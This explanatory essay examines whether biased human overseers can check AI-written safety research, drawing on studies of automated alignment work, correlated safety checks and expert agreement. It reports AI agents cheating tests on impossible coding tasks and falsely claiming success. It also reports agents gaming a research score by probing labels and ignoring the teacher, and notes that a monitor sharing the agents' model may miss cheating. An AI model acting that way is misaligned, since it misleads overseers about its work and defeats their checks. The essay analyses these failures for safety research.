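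A method that worked on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen would probably switch to such a method if it had Manhattan Project-scale funding, but otherwise expects it to take decades too. Geneticists can learn from millions of people who already carry different genes, whereas someone testing a brain implant or a gene edit on a volunteer might wait a year for a single result.

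## Whether biased people can check the AI that corrects them

Enhanced overseers are probably decades away, so the people who decide whether to trust an AI's corrections will have the biases it is meant to correct. Suppose the hospital's board wants to be less optimistic about launches, tries several AI advisers and keeps the one whose advice seems wisest. If the members underrate unreported faults, an adviser that gives those faults proper weight will seem alarmist to them. They may instead keep one that shares their bias and argues for it more persuasively than they could.

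The general argument has three premises:

1. People train an AI on their own judgements, or choose it because they approve of its advice.
2. On the tasks that matter most, those judgements are systematically flawed.
3. Optimising an AI for approval removes the errors that people notice, so the errors that remain are mostly ones they miss.

So people's approval doesn't show whether the AI has corrected their bias, and the board would need some other way to find out.

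### Wrong without any intent to deceive

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. It examines a plan for AI agents to take over alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Each generation of agents would help estimate how likely the next one is to be scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). The paper argues that even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming, their safety assessments could be convincing and badly wrong.

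Safety research includes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Spotting a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people reliably recognise buses. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if people's judgement of the result is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding what a model's score on an honesty test implies about its behaviour once it has real power, and combining hundreds of such results into a single estimate of risk.

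Human researchers also get these things wrong, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find. Training on human feedback removes the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that no person would make, so nobody looks for them. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in a test file's name, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can produce more research than anyone can read carefully, and some of their arguments may eventually rely on concepts that people can't follow.

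Most of the evidence so far is of cruder errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite findings that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures suggest that training can reward the appearance of success. They don't measure how many subtler errors get through, because the developers could only count the errors they caught.

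### Ten checks with one mistake in common

Even research without errors can add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest an agent isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten conclusions may be wrong.

Suppose each of ten checks has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the checks are independent, all ten will miss it once in ten billion cases. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten share a mistaken assumption that hides the flaw, they will all miss it at least 5% of the time. The table shows how much this matters to someone who thought, before the checks, that the model had a 20% chance of being flawed. It assumes that a sound model always passes.

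| Checks that the model passed | Chance that a flaw gets past them all | Remaining chance that the model is flawed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 10% | 2.4% |
| Ten, independent | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 40 billion |
| Ten, with a 5% chance of a shared mistake | 5% | 1.2% |
| Twenty, with the same 5% chance | 5% | 1.2% |
| Ten with that chance, plus one that doesn't use the assumption | 0.5% | 0.12% |

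Ten more checks that rely on the same assumption add almost nothing, while one check that doesn't rely on it cuts the remaining risk by a factor of ten. It is hard to recognize that checks could share a mistake and to estimate how likely that is. Before 2008, many banks estimated how often mortgages would default together using data from years when house prices had mostly risen, and their models failed together when prices fell.

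Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to three sources: agents that share training and data, human reviewers who share biases, and research that shares methods. A company could deal with the first by using models from different developers, but the same reviewers might still approve all of them for the same bad reason.

### Letting results decide

The most direct reply is that the first premise is false. A computer can check a proof, run a program's tests or compare a forecast with what happened, so developers can reward an AI for correct answers whether or not anyone likes them.

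Anthropic has tried this on safety research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A weak model, the teacher, labels training examples and gets some wrong. The agents had to find a way to train a stronger model, the student, so that it outperformed its teacher. The score was

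(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

so 0 means that the student was no better than the teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days on existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The methods did less well elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the second-best worked on mathematics but worsened results on code. Anthropic then tried what it calls the agents' most effective method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and found no statistically significant improvement. Wen and colleagues report that the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise, and that the method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment.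 The method that scored 0.97 doesn't seem to have been tested at that scale.

The agents also found ways to raise their score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, and ignored the teacher. Agents also changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to discover the correct label. Wen and colleagues caught these tricks but hadn't predicted any of them. So the third premise can still apply when a score replaces approval. Optimisation then exploits whatever the score fails to measure, and somebody still has to detect the exploits.

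*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a later study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, is more encouraging. They reply to Bowkis and colleagues that in their experiment an objective test, not a fallible person, decides whether a fix works. Their agents worked on ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. For every failure, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. Anthropic reports a further trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours correcting an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's usual training, had closed 72%.

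This success depended on people having several good tests for each failure. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't generalise. The check for cheating may also have had a weakness of the kind in the table, because the monitor and the agents were the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work, but it could have missed tricks that neither it nor the agents recognised as cheating.

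Anthropic concedes that such tests are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that some failures may be too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) groups test design with conceptual research, which is harder to automate because progress is hard to verify. An AI can be trained on a test without anyone's approval, but a person still has to judge whether the test measures the right thing.

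### Knowing good work when you see it

One objection to the second premise is that people can recognise better reasoning than they can produce. Wen and colleagues needed far less time to understand and check the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them.

People can check the AI best when it points to something specific. If it reports that a safety study ignored a possible cause, a researcher can check the study for that cause. But the researcher can't confirm a report that the study ignored nothing important without searching for omissions themselves. A board that hopes to launch will also prefer to hear that nothing important was ignored.

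*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well experts agree on what good safety research looks like. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals, discussed their scores in pairs, and revised them. The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers who were not in their discussion.

| Preferences included | Before discussion | After discussion |
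| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those held with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

Agreement began at 53%, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. Discussion and the confidence filter together raised it to 68%, but neither produced clear agreement alone. If two researchers are each right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, they agree *q*² + (1 − *q*)² of the time. By that formula, 53% agreement means each is right about 62% of the time, and 68% agreement means each is right about 80% of the time.

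That would be a large improvement, but a shared bias can raise agreement without making anyone more accurate, as with raters working under strain. The filter also left only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion, so it identified a minority of cases where expert judgement seems usable and helped little with the rest. With so few comparisons, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from the high 50s to the high 70s.

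Discussion can probably resolve some disagreements between researchers but not others. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, which a colleague can point out. They attribute another 23% to different expectations, for example about how future AI systems will behave, which discussion won't settle.

AI models can't yet take over this job. Baig and colleagues chose 92 pairs of proposals in which one was clearly preferred, and they estimate that experts pick the preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and the other models did little or no better than chance. Even a model that reached 77% would only have learned to predict the experts' choices, including any bias they share.

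### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Perhaps an AI that learns to reason well on tasks with checkable answers will also reason well on tasks without them. If so, nobody would need to judge its work on those tasks during training.

Some skill carries over between mathematics and open-ended requests. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on competition mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. Its win rate against an old version of GPT-4 on a set of open-ended requests rose from 26.5% to 64.2%. Training on chat requests instead, with a reward model built from people's preferences, raised it to 79.4%. The chat-trained model also became about as good at mathematics as the math-trained one, without being shown any correct answers.

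However, another AI judged the open-ended answers, so this result shows that the answers became more appealing to a judge. The argument concerns tasks where appealing answers can be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about writing, a fuzzy task that AI already does well. People can tell good writing from bad fairly reliably, so AI's success at writing is weak evidence about tasks where people can't reliably judge the results.

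Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested the idea under harder conditions. They tried to get correct judgements out of models either without any labels or after training on very easy questions, such as which of two numbers is larger. No technique was reliable:

- On school mathematics, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy if the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions.
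- When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them mainly by political leaning.
- The methods were about as confident about political opinions, which have no agreed answer, as about mathematics.

These experiments used older models and left out some common training methods, so newer systems may do better. The more lasting concern is that Canavan and colleagues found the failures only because they knew the right answers. On a task beyond human ability, the same failures could stay hidden until they did serious harm.

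Bowkis and colleagues raise the same difficulty. To confirm that a skill has carried over to a hard task, someone has to evaluate performance on that task, which people couldn't do in the first place. The researchers see two possible solutions. One is a theory of how AI systems generalise that is good enough to predict whether the skill will carry over, but nobody has such a theory yet. The other is scalable oversight, such as debate, but they doubt that current methods can combine many uncertain and correlated answers.

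### Fewer errors, but hidden ones

The third premise can be true even of an AI that has improved a great deal. Suppose an AI's safety reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80 and miss 20. Training on the reviewers' approval removes 90% of the noticeable errors and none of the others, which leaves 8 noticeable errors and 20 that reviewers miss. The share of errors that reviewers miss has risen from 20% to 71%, but the reports are far more accurate.

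So an overseer may be right to prefer the trained AI, but would be wrong to judge its accuracy by the 8 errors that reviewers can still find. Training can also make an AI worse by adding hidden errors, as when RLHF made a model's wrong answers more convincing. Reviewers would see the same improvement whether training had made the AI better or worse.

Overseers could allow for this by giving less weight to all AI-written research. That would guard against overconfidence, but it would also waste much of the good research, because it would discount sound papers along with unsound ones.

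### A forecast, a safety assessment and a moral question

Suppose an AI tells a hospital's board that there is a 30% chance of pharmacists reporting a serious fault in the dose checker within six months. The board's biases do little to stop it from checking this forecast, because it can wait and see whether a report comes in. Over enough forecasts, the AI's record will show how accurate it is, whatever the board thinks of its reasoning. But the board can still be misled if it treats the number of reports as the number of faults. Pharmacists who have stopped reading the warnings will report few faults, and an AI trained on their reports will underestimate how often faults occur.

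An AI might conclude that a new model wouldn't resist being shut down if it controlled a company's servers, but nobody can safely hand over the servers to find out. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for AISI's alignment team, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". Other sciences have recovered from shared mistakes by acting on them and being proved wrong. Bowkis and colleagues cite the aether, the medium that 19th-century physicists thought carried light. Experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 ended that belief, which had done no great harm in the meantime. A developer that wrongly deploys a dangerous model may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

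The argument is strongest in this case because all three premises are plausible. People can still test the checking process where they know the truth. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, or tasks that experts can judge but the reviewers can't. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a set of research papers while another looks for them with AI help. If the second team finds 18 of 20, it probably catches most errors of that kind. But people can plant only errors they can think of, so the result is weaker evidence about errors that only an agent would make. A developer would still need evidence from methods with different assumptions, and would do well to increase a model's power in steps small enough that a mistake would be survivable.

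No test result would settle a moral question, even if testing were safe. The dose checker might save ten patients for each one it harms, and the board might ask an AI whether it is right to launch it. If the standard is what the members would endorse after reflection, their approval helps make an answer correct for them, which weakens the argument. But the AI could still win that approval by changing what they care about.

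People can still check for some errors in moral reasoning. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well models handle subjects such as philosophy, where nobody can verify the conclusion. Most of the index depends on how well a model rates arguments, but part of it checks consistency. A model that gives "A and B" a higher probability than A has made a mistake whether or not A is true, and a person can see this without any moral insight.

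The best model scored 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. But one researcher rated nearly all the arguments, so a high score partly reflects agreement with that person. Other experts who rated some of the arguments mostly agreed with the researcher. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that training a model for this kind of work mainly made it better at spotting poor critiques. That would help the board discard bad arguments for and against the launch, but would help less with choosing between two good ones.

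The board could therefore use AI to find factual mistakes, contradictions and weak arguments, and check each finding itself. If the members still disagree, a verdict shared by several similar AI systems would be weak evidence that the verdict is right, because the systems may have learned from the same kind of approval.
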